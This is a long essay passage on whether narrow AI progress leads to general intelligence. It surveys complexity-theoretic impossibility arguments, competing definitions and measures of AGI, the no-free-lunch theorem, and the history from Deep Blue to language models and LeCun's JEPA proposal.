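Dr. Ingenia's method should find a program that at least beats chance when a perfect program exists, and it cannot find one when no short program beats chance. She could therefore use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so her fast method cannot exist.

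Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks, and that people who find it human-like have not tested it hard enough. They also think building the system piece by piece won't help. If engineers could build and assemble the parts quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

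### Guerzhoy's reply

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates the error in the second step of the reduction. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it data that may have nothing to do with people. A method could work on human data and fail on this other data. The proof's appendix avoids this problem by requiring the method to succeed "regardless of the distribution", but then the theorem is no longer about imitating people. It becomes the claim that no fast method can learn every pattern a short program could produce, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s.

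Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of human chess games contains almost no illegal moves, and most strings of letters never occur in human writing. A learning method can use these regularities. Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem does not allow completely arbitrary distributions, because a computer must be able to generate examples from them efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this condition excludes far too little. It allows, for instance, a distribution in which people's replies are mostly ungrammatical nonsense.

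He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The proof doesn't depend on any special feature of human behaviour, so we can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of pictures. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have been doing it successfully since 2012. It would even show that a machine could not learn to tell bright images from dark ones by their average brightness. Since machines can learn both tasks, the proof can't show that human behaviour is unlearnable.

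The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular problem is hard because it belongs to a family of problems that is hard in general. Deciding whether a list of "either-or" conditions can all be true together is intractable in general, on the usual assumptions, but easy if each condition offers only two alternatives. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* makes a similar inference when it argues that, because finding proofs is so hard in general, advances in AI will not radically change how difficult it is to settle important open questions. The general result still holds, but AI systems settled several such questions in 2026.

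A defender of the Ingenia theorem might argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes every pattern after all. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include what people write down along the way, the algorithm may be much easier to learn. If the data leave out these intermediate steps, some of the behaviour may well be unlearnable, but in an uninteresting sense. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, and no one would call a machine unintelligent for failing to do so.

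A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. No method beats the rest when averaged over all possible problems (the no-free-lunch theorem), but a method can still suit the problems that actually occur. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know of a design that suits human behaviour as a whole, and he accepts that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

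Van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls success inevitable needs a method guaranteed to find a human-like program in a realistic amount of time, and that no one has such a method. But most engineering starts without a guarantee. For example, nobody had proved that neural networks would learn to label photographs before they did. The theorem therefore gives no particular reason to think the path claim is false, although the claim still needs evidence.

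### What an impossibility proof would have to show

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of theorems about the limits of AI and find that some are too specific to apply widely or depend on unstated assumptions. They point out that an impossibility theorem can show either that a particular problem has no solution or that no method solves every problem in some set. Theorems of the second kind rarely count against general intelligence, because people can't solve every problem in such sets either.

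A valid proof would therefore need a mathematical definition of general intelligence that people meet. A definition that requires a system to make no errors, or to learn any pattern, excludes people as well as machines. The proof would have to show that no computer could meet the definition, even one that works nothing like a brain. It would also have to depend on some special feature of the abilities the definition covers, so that it did not rule out things machines already do.

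If intelligence means performance, a suitable program exists in principle, because an enormous lookup table could match a person's responses over a whole lifetime. The table could also include every theorem a mathematician proves, since no mathematician lives long enough to prove more than a finite number. A proof that no computer could be generally intelligent would therefore have to show that every suitable program is too large to store, too slow to run or too hard to find.

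It is hard to see how anyone could prove that all such programs are too large or too slow, given that a brain that fits in a skull produces human behaviour. The proof would have to identify something the brain does that a computer of practical size cannot do, or cannot do fast enough.

A proof that generally intelligent programs are all too hard to find would have to be consistent with evolution having produced human intelligence. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if no physical process can efficiently produce beings with human-level language, then either humans are an astronomically unlikely accident or the usual assumptions about which problems are intractable are false. But these assumptions concern how difficulty grows as problems get larger, and evolution had to solve a problem of only one size, with billions of years and a whole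 planet to do it. A proof could still show that engineers won't repeat evolution's success within a century, but it would need to estimate how many steps the search takes, which neither Hirahara's result nor the Ingenia theorem does.

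## What makes intelligence general

The path claim needs a definition of general intelligence as much as an impossibility proof does, since nobody can judge whether improvement leads to general intelligence without knowing what would count as reaching it. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, they write. Legg has since co-written three quite different accounts of general intelligence.

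### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common, and defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one head if the coins are fair, but it may be zero or two if they are biased, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while.

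Their formula adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer program could describe:

Υ(π) = sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (Υ is the Greek letter upsilon) |
| μ | One environment, including the rewards it gives |
| E | All computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
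| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit |

K measures complexity by the length of the shortest description. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short description, because a program can print a zero in a loop, but most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

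Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward choosing the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

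The formula gives sensible results for narrow AI. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, collects almost all the reward available in chess. But the formula gives chess a tiny weight because chess is complicated, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter calculate that it would score lower than a very crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

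Nobody can calculate the score, because no algorithm can work out K for every environment. The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could choose a machine with chess built in, so that one bit was enough to describe the game. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, at least as much as all other environments combined, and Deep Blue would outrank every agent that played chess badly enough. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple reference machines, and they expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But they concede that it can change the order of two agents and that they have no elegant solution.

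### Chollet on learning new skills

Legg and Hutter care only about how well an agent performs. They say that they would count Block's lookup table as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees with this approach. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet 2019), he argues that developers can buy any amount of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some of the notation, his formula is:

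intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected value of (generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience))]

"Value" is how much we care about the task, and "skill" is the level the system has to reach. "Priors" are what the system already knows about the task before training, and "experience" is the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet measures both relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.4 units of experience, its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1. If the second needs 0.9, its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

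Generalisation difficulty is how far a solution to the real task differs from the simplest solution to the training examples. Chollet gives the example of points on a line, where −0.75 has the label "no" and 0.15 has the label "yes". The rule "yes if the number is above zero" fits both. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "yes", the rule fails. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled the new point correctly.

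Block's table would score close to zero on this measure, because its programmers supplied all the answers in advance and left it nothing to learn. Chollet's formula therefore supports Block's conclusion that the table is unintelligent, without relying on understanding or consciousness.

Under this formula, a doctor who learned slowly but now makes better diagnoses than anyone else would, oddly, count as less intelligent than a mediocre colleague who learned quickly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces entirely to it. Chollet wanted a definition that would direct research toward flexible systems, and he does not claim that his is the one true definition. He built a set of puzzles called ARC to test for that flexibility.

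He also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of ranking every possible agent on an absolute scale. In his view, intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and researchers can currently assess it meaningfully only on the range of tasks people care about.

### Definitions that use people as the standard

The remaining definitions compare machines with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" (later renamed "Exceptional") the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Characterizing AI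 Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI on this scheme, whereas the systems of around 2024 were only Emerging AGI.

People often confuse a system's breadth with its level of performance. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas goes further and says that AGI arrived with language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended set of things. He uses "general" to mean breadth alone, while most people who talk about AGI also expect a high level of performance.

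The scheme's weak point is its treatment of breadth. It has five levels of performance above "No AI" but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). To be Competent AGI, a system has to reach the median on "most" tasks, which leaves open which tasks to include. A system that failed every task involving pictures might pass on one list of tasks and fail on another.

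Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do supply a list. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory, is a co-author. Hendrycks and colleagues drew ten domains from it and gave each a weight of 10 percent:

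| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | **27** | **57** |

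The questions are often easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, or what the user talked about yesterday. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts it as a strength that the domains come from an existing theory, since nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing how a system performs. But it also points out that breadth here means covering the domains, which is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions. The definition therefore leaves out much of what Chollet means by intelligence.

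Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90 percent while being unable to store any new memories, which they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) makes the same complaint about the equal weights, since a system with excellent speed and no long-term memory still gets 9 points for speed.

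The framework proposed by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind scores an AI system separately on ten faculties, with no total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Researchers would give the system a wide range of unpublished tests, give the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, and report what percentage of the people the system beat on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrated this with hypothetical systems and did not score any real ones.

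Their comparison group is less demanding than the one in *Levels of AGI*. A system that reasons better than the median adult may still reason worse than the median engineer. The two lists of ten also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks and leave out physical skills. Burnell and colleagues include producing movements, and they treat speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

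They also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including any built-in tools, although they admit this is a little like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues think that when a system looks things up because its own memory is unreliable, the lookups hide a weakness. It makes sense to allow tools when testing what work a machine can do, but to remove them when testing which abilities the underlying model lacks.

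### The no-free-lunch theorem

Every definition so far depends on which tasks or environments count, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows why it has to. Suppose there are three inputs, and a hidden rule gives the answer "yes" or "no" for each. There are 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, possible rules. A learner sees the answers for the first two inputs and has to predict the third. One learner always predicts that the third answer will be the same as the second, and another always predicts the opposite:

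| Rule (answers for inputs 1, 2 and 3) | "Same as the second" | "Opposite of the second" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong |

Each method predicts the third answer correctly under four of the eight possible rules. No method can do better, because exactly two rules always fit the first two answers, and they give different answers for the third input. Any prediction is therefore right under one and wrong under the other. The same holds for larger problems, so all learners do equally well on unseen cases when we average over every possible rule.

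The average treats all the rules as equally likely. If the world contained only the four rules whose last two answers match, "same as the second" would be right every time. Learning from examples therefore depends on an inductive bias, or set of assumptions, that suits the learner's surroundings. Chollet notes that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. Legg and Hutter reply similarly to critics who cite the theorem against them, pointing out that their formula gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

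### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. People are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves, he said. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and called brains "extremely general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

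As Hassabis argues, an intelligence can be general, in the sense of working across a very wide range of tasks, without being universal. If "general" means equally good at every possible problem, LeCun is right that no intelligence is general, and the no-free-lunch theorem explains why. But people, chess programs and thermostats would then all count as specialised, and we could no longer use the word to mark the obvious difference between them.

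Chollet had already combined the two views in 2019 by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. The human body evolved for life on the African savanna, yet people can climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. They cannot survive unaided on Venus or in most of the universe. He thinks the mind is similar. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, much worse at finding the longest one, and effectively unable to solve navigation puzzles in four dimensions.

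Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat, but said that in theory a general system can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI models are approximate Turing machines. This part of his reply is weaker. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can carry out any algorithm, but learning means finding the right rule from examples. Even a perfect Turing machine would predict the third answer correctly for only half of the eight rules. Enough data would include the third answer, but then there would be nothing left to predict.

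Hassabis's better argument is that people invented chess, science and passenger jets with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence of unusual breadth, and the fact that a machine plays chess better does little to weaken it.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what "general" means. LeCun also predicted that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and the theorem cannot settle whether he is right. Humans show that a learner with the right assumptions can handle a wide range of tasks in this world. Whether the assumptions built into neural networks suit the same range of tasks is an empirical question.

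### Ranking intelligences on one line

Harris assumes a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, find the same assumption in the work of Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, two influential writers on the future of AI, who place narrow AI below people and superintelligence above them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, but they argue that there are a great many goals and environments, and that any way of weighing these against each other is arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give a very different number.

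Two published measures show how this can happen. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out because they want to measure the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to sensing and movement, citing evidence that the body is central to human cognition. Its scale has three scores: 0, 0.5 and 1. Imagine a chatbot and a household robot with these results:

| | Chatbot | Robot |
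|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fluid reasoning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Visual reasoning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Verbal reasoning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sensing and movement | 0 | 1 |
| **Average without sensing and movement** | **0.88** | **0.5** |
| **Score if sensing and movement count for half** | **0.44** | **0.75** |

The chatbot is well ahead under one weighting and well behind under the other, although neither machine has changed. Both weightings are reasonable, and more testing would not show which is correct.

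The argument still allows some comparisons. If one system does at least as well as another on every ability and better on some, its total score is higher under any positive weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so the claim that it was more capable within those domains does not depend on weighting them equally. However, the claim that it was 57 percent of the way to AGI does depend on the equal weights. If long-term memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop to about 32 percent.

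Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for minds whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from ours. They warn against inferring too much from one result. A machine that makes a mistake no person would make may still have general intelligence, just as people do despite being fooled by optical illusions, and a machine that scores high on an IQ test may lack it. Their warning seems right, and it follows from the fact that intelligence involves many abilities.

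They also expect people to keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures, but this does not follow. A system's abilities can be very uneven and still all be above the human level. And a definition that sets a separate standard for each faculty, such as Burnell and colleagues', does not need a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that any list of faculties favours what people happen to be good at. That is a fair objection to calling the list a measure of intelligence in general, but it matters much less if the question is whether a machine can do what people do.

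### Why human test scores correlate

Psychologists do have a single number for people, called g, for general intelligence. It is the statistical factor that accounts for why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Sarah Constantin, a friend of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, suggested that g might measure something that would still make sense well beyond the human range. Aaronson put this to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has defended using g to compare people.

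Pinker replied that g is "completely irrelevant to AI", in an exchange that Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines also tend to have better sound systems, but this correlation doesn't explain how an engine works. He thought g probably reflects the health of the brain, which would affect many abilities. A computer program need not have anything comparable. In the 1970s, a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

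Suppose three people score 40, 60 and 80 on vocabulary and 45, 55 and 85 on remembering digits. The scores rise together, so a single number for each person would predict both fairly well. If we add a program that scores 0 on vocabulary and 100 on digits, the correlation across the four becomes negative. The original correlation described the group of three people, and we can't use it to predict the scores of a new member with a different design.

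Legg and Hutter also caution that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the person taking them is not just a collection of special-purpose methods for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for people, but a developer could build such a machine, and it would be nearly useless for anything else.

Machines might also have a general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found that many abilities of AI systems correlate highly with the amount of computation used in their initial training. But such a factor could group abilities differently from the human one. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, which would be astonishing in a healthy person.

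Pinker also concluded that superintelligence is as incoherent as the "superpower" of a comic-book hero, because it bundles together abilities that have no common mechanism. Aaronson answered that a sceptic in the nineteenth century could have said the same about a single device for doing calculations, playing music and talking to friends. Aaronson's argument is stronger, because a machine can have many abilities whether or not they correlate in people, and we have to study machines to find out whether those abilities share a mechanism.

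### What the path claim means on each definition

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the claim that narrow AI leads to general AI means that continued improvement will keep raising a system's expected reward across computable environments. This definition comes closest to Harris's picture of a single scale. But it sets no score at which intelligence becomes general, and nobody can calculate people's score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is devoted to processing information from the human senses. A machine could therefore exceed the human score and still be unable to do most human jobs.

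Under Chollet's definition, to claim that narrow AI leads to general AI is to predict that future systems will learn unfamiliar skills from about as little experience as people need. A model that gets better at law because its developers added a million legal documents to its training data has gained skill, but may not have gained intelligence in his sense. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers Musser interviewed, similarly says that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and still learn and reason better.

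*Levels of AGI* already puts language models in its general column. For these systems, the claim that narrow AI leads to general AI becomes a claim about rising from the Emerging level to the Competent level or higher. Two people could agree about everything these systems can do, even if one thinks AI has been general since the first chatbots and the other thinks AGI is still far off.

Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, the claim that narrow AI leads to general AI becomes a forecast that a system's total score will reach 100 percent. A system that scores zero in one of the ten domains cannot exceed 90 percent, however much it improves in the other nine, so progress in some domains is not enough. Burnell and colleagues' framework sets no official threshold, but a natural one is to beat the median person on all ten faculties. A system that fell short on one faculty would then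 not qualify, even after years of progress on the other nine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would replace the claim that narrow AI leads to general AI with many separate claims, each about a particular range of goals and environments. For example, continued improvement might well produce a machine that can do any office job but not one that can look after a small child.

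## Whether progress on narrow tasks is progress toward general intelligence

People who expect general AI often think it lies on a continuum with narrow AI. Treder (2005), in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", such as diagnosing heart disease or landing an aeroplane. Kurzweil expected these systems to take on more and more tasks until they were general.

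Progress on a narrow task could lead to general AI in at least four ways. Researchers might extend a narrow system to other tasks. Its method might work on other tasks even if the system does not. The system might help researchers build better AI. Or people might combine it with other narrow systems to make a general one. The history of AI supports some of these possibilities much better than others.

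### The first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Hubert Dreyfus found a recurring pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in the AI of his time. He pointed out that US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years and still had no program that could reliably choose the right word from context. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a program he had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice.

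The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. He called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

The comparison works because someone who climbs a tree does get a few metres closer to the moon. But they can't reach it by getting better at climbing, since every tree has a top. Dreyfus thought the climber would do better to come down and discover fire or the wheel.

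In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies about AI, the first of which is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Her examples are systems that people hailed as steps toward something much bigger: Deep Blue; Watson, an IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011; and GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. She thinks the main obstacle has always been giving machines common sense, which includes a basic grasp of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations. She wrote that nobody yet knew how to do this.

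Dreyfus and Mitchell are right that nobody can infer progress toward general AI just from an impressive performance on one task, but the performance may still be progress. The Wright brothers' first powered flight covered only 37 metres, yet it was a step toward crossing the Atlantic, because aeroplanes with better engines and wings could fly much farther. To tell whether a narrow system is a similar step toward general AI, we have to see what happens when people extend it.

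### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Chess programs improved almost every year after 1956, according to Brey (2001), and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula its engineers had designed for chess. The formula was useless for anything else, and searching that fast was not enough even for Go, another board game.

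A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, while a Go player has about 250. Looking four moves ahead means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences in chess and 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, in Go. A program that checks 200 million sequences a second would need less than a hundredth of a second for chess and about 20 seconds for Go. Looking eight moves ahead would take it about three hours for chess and 2,400 years for Go. Programs can safely skip many of these sequences, but Go was also harder because nobody could write a good formula for scoring its positions.

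DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to score positions instead. Yann LeCun explains the general design in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by James Manyika of Google. One component suggests promising moves and another scores the positions they lead to, so the program explores only a small part of the tree of possible moves.

AlphaGo first learned from games between people. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by playing against itself. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, worked without being told how moves change the board. It learned to predict what matters for choosing a move, such as who is likely to win. It played those games about as well as AlphaZero or better, and also learned 57 Atari video games. DeepMind later used it to compress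 YouTube videos.

At each stage the method worked for more tasks, but the trained systems stayed narrow. AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go, because DeepMind trained a new network for each game. The method also needed a clear score and an enormous amount of practice, which are not available to someone working out how to comfort a friend.

### How predicting text rewards many skills

Language models are a better example of a single system whose abilities broadened. They are first trained to predict the next word, an objective as narrow as winning at chess. The network gives every possible next word a probability, and its penalty is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. This is Shannon's formula for the information the word carries. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty.

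Suppose the text is a bill for items costing 14, 23 and 31 dollars, and the next word is the total, 68. A network that can predict only that a two-digit number comes next, and so gives all 90 the same probability, has a penalty of log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. A network that can add, and gives 68 a probability of 0.9, has a penalty of about 0.15 bits. Similarly, in a story where someone leaves ice cream on a hot stove, knowledge of what heat does to ice cream makes "melted" easier to predict. The objective is narrow, but the text covers a wide range of subjects, so almost any knowledge or skill that affects what people write can lower the penalty somewhere. A chess program gets no such benefit from knowledge unrelated to the game.

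This also helps explain why bigger models have more abilities. Grammar helps with nearly every sentence, so a network learns it early. If sums appeared only once in a million words, learning to add would lower the average penalty by about 0.000006 bits per word. A small network can reduce its penalty more by using its limited capacity for common patterns, while a large network trained on more text has room for rarer ones as well. But lowering the penalty doesn't guarantee understanding. As Mitchell points out, neural networks often learn shortcuts that give the right answers on their training data for the wrong reasons, and these lower the penalty too.

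In 2019 researchers at OpenAI got GPT-2 to summarise articles by adding "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read"), which internet users write before a summary. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, could often do a task when given a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This is called few-shot learning. Given a few worked sums, it could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it got only about 80 percent of three-digit sums and about a quarter of four-digit sums right.

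The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Mitchell that GPT-3 was a real step toward general intelligence because of its few-shot learning, the ability to learn a task from a few examples. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as video games, and tasks with very little, but he argued that few-shot learning was progress on that gap. Deep Blue could not have learned draughts from three examples, or even from three million. Ngo seems to have been right, since later language models kept the ability to learn from a few examples and extended it to much harder tasks.

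He also drew a different conclusion from Mitchell's observation that chess and Go are easier for machines than things people do without thinking. He suggested that if those games turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might too. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 support his suggestion about mathematics. Language models have also become good at conversation, which Mitchell had listed among the hardest challenges for machines.

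It can be very hard to recognise a first step at the time. In 1948 Shannon produced imitation English from statistics on which words follow which, and engineers spent decades improving models of this kind for uses like speech recognition. An engineer in 1990 who called this work progress toward a machine that could discuss the law would have sounded like the man who climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon. Yet predicting the next word was the right objective, though it took neural networks, much more text and much more computing power to show this.

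### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but eventually held them back. Simpler methods that kept improving with more computing power then overtook those programs. Sutton considered search and learning the most important of these methods, and his examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers want their own insights to matter.

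Dreyfus had similarly written in 1965 that programs without human-like rules of thumb did at least as well as programs with them, wherever anyone had compared the two. The Logic Theorist relied on such rules, but a program by the logician Hao Wang did better without them, proving every theorem in the Logic Theorist's test set in under five minutes.

Sutton's lesson helps identify what carries over from narrow AI. Deep Blue's formula for judging chess positions was a dead end, but AlphaGo, like Deep Blue, used large-scale search. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, also came from work on a narrow task. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Narrow work can therefore matter a great deal if it produces a general method, but the people doing it may not know which part of it will last.

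The lesson shows only that search and learning tend to beat the alternatives, not that they will reach general intelligence. It also does not clearly favour language models. In a 2025 interview, Sutton criticised them for learning from what people have written instead of from their own experience, and suggested that systems that learn from experience could overtake them.

### LeCun's case against language models

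LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he thinks language models are the wrong route to general intelligence and that several conceptual breakthroughs are still needed.

LeCun's main objection is that predicting every detail works for text but not for the physical world. A language model can give a probability to each word because the number of words is limited. Even a tiny black-and-white picture, with 10 rows of 10 dots, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with 31 digits. A real video frame has vastly more, and many of its details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, are impossible to predict. LeCun spent at least ten years trying to teach machines about the world by having them predict video, and he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

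His alternative is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system turns what it observes into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details, and another part predicts the next description. Scientists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking each molecule. During training, the system may learn to give everything the same description, which makes its predictions perfect but useless.

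LeCun also argues that planning needs a world model, which predicts the results of the system's actions. A planner can use these predictions to search for actions that lead to a goal. He says a pure language model just produces one piece of text after another. Some newer systems generate many possible answers and pick the best, but he considers this a very primitive form of search.

He also objects to how developers train models to answer questions. Training can cover the common questions, but there are endless unusual ones, and a model that seemed brilliant may respond to one of them with nonsense.

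The objection about unusual questions looks weaker after 2026, because a model can't have learned the proof of an unsolved problem from its training data. But mathematics is a favourable case, since a computer can check a proof, and LeCun notes that developers can train systems on programs and proofs without asking people to rate every answer. His argument about the physical world is stronger. He concedes that predicting every detail is "not too much of a problem" in language, so he could be right about robots even if language models go on to do most intellectual work.

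It is less clear how much LeCun's point about planning counts against the path claim. He says that systems that search among several answers are no longer pure language models, but a defender of the path claim can reply that adding search to a language model is one way to improve it. But if general AI turned out to need JEPA or another quite different design, improving today's language models would not have been enough.

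### Narrow tools that speed up research

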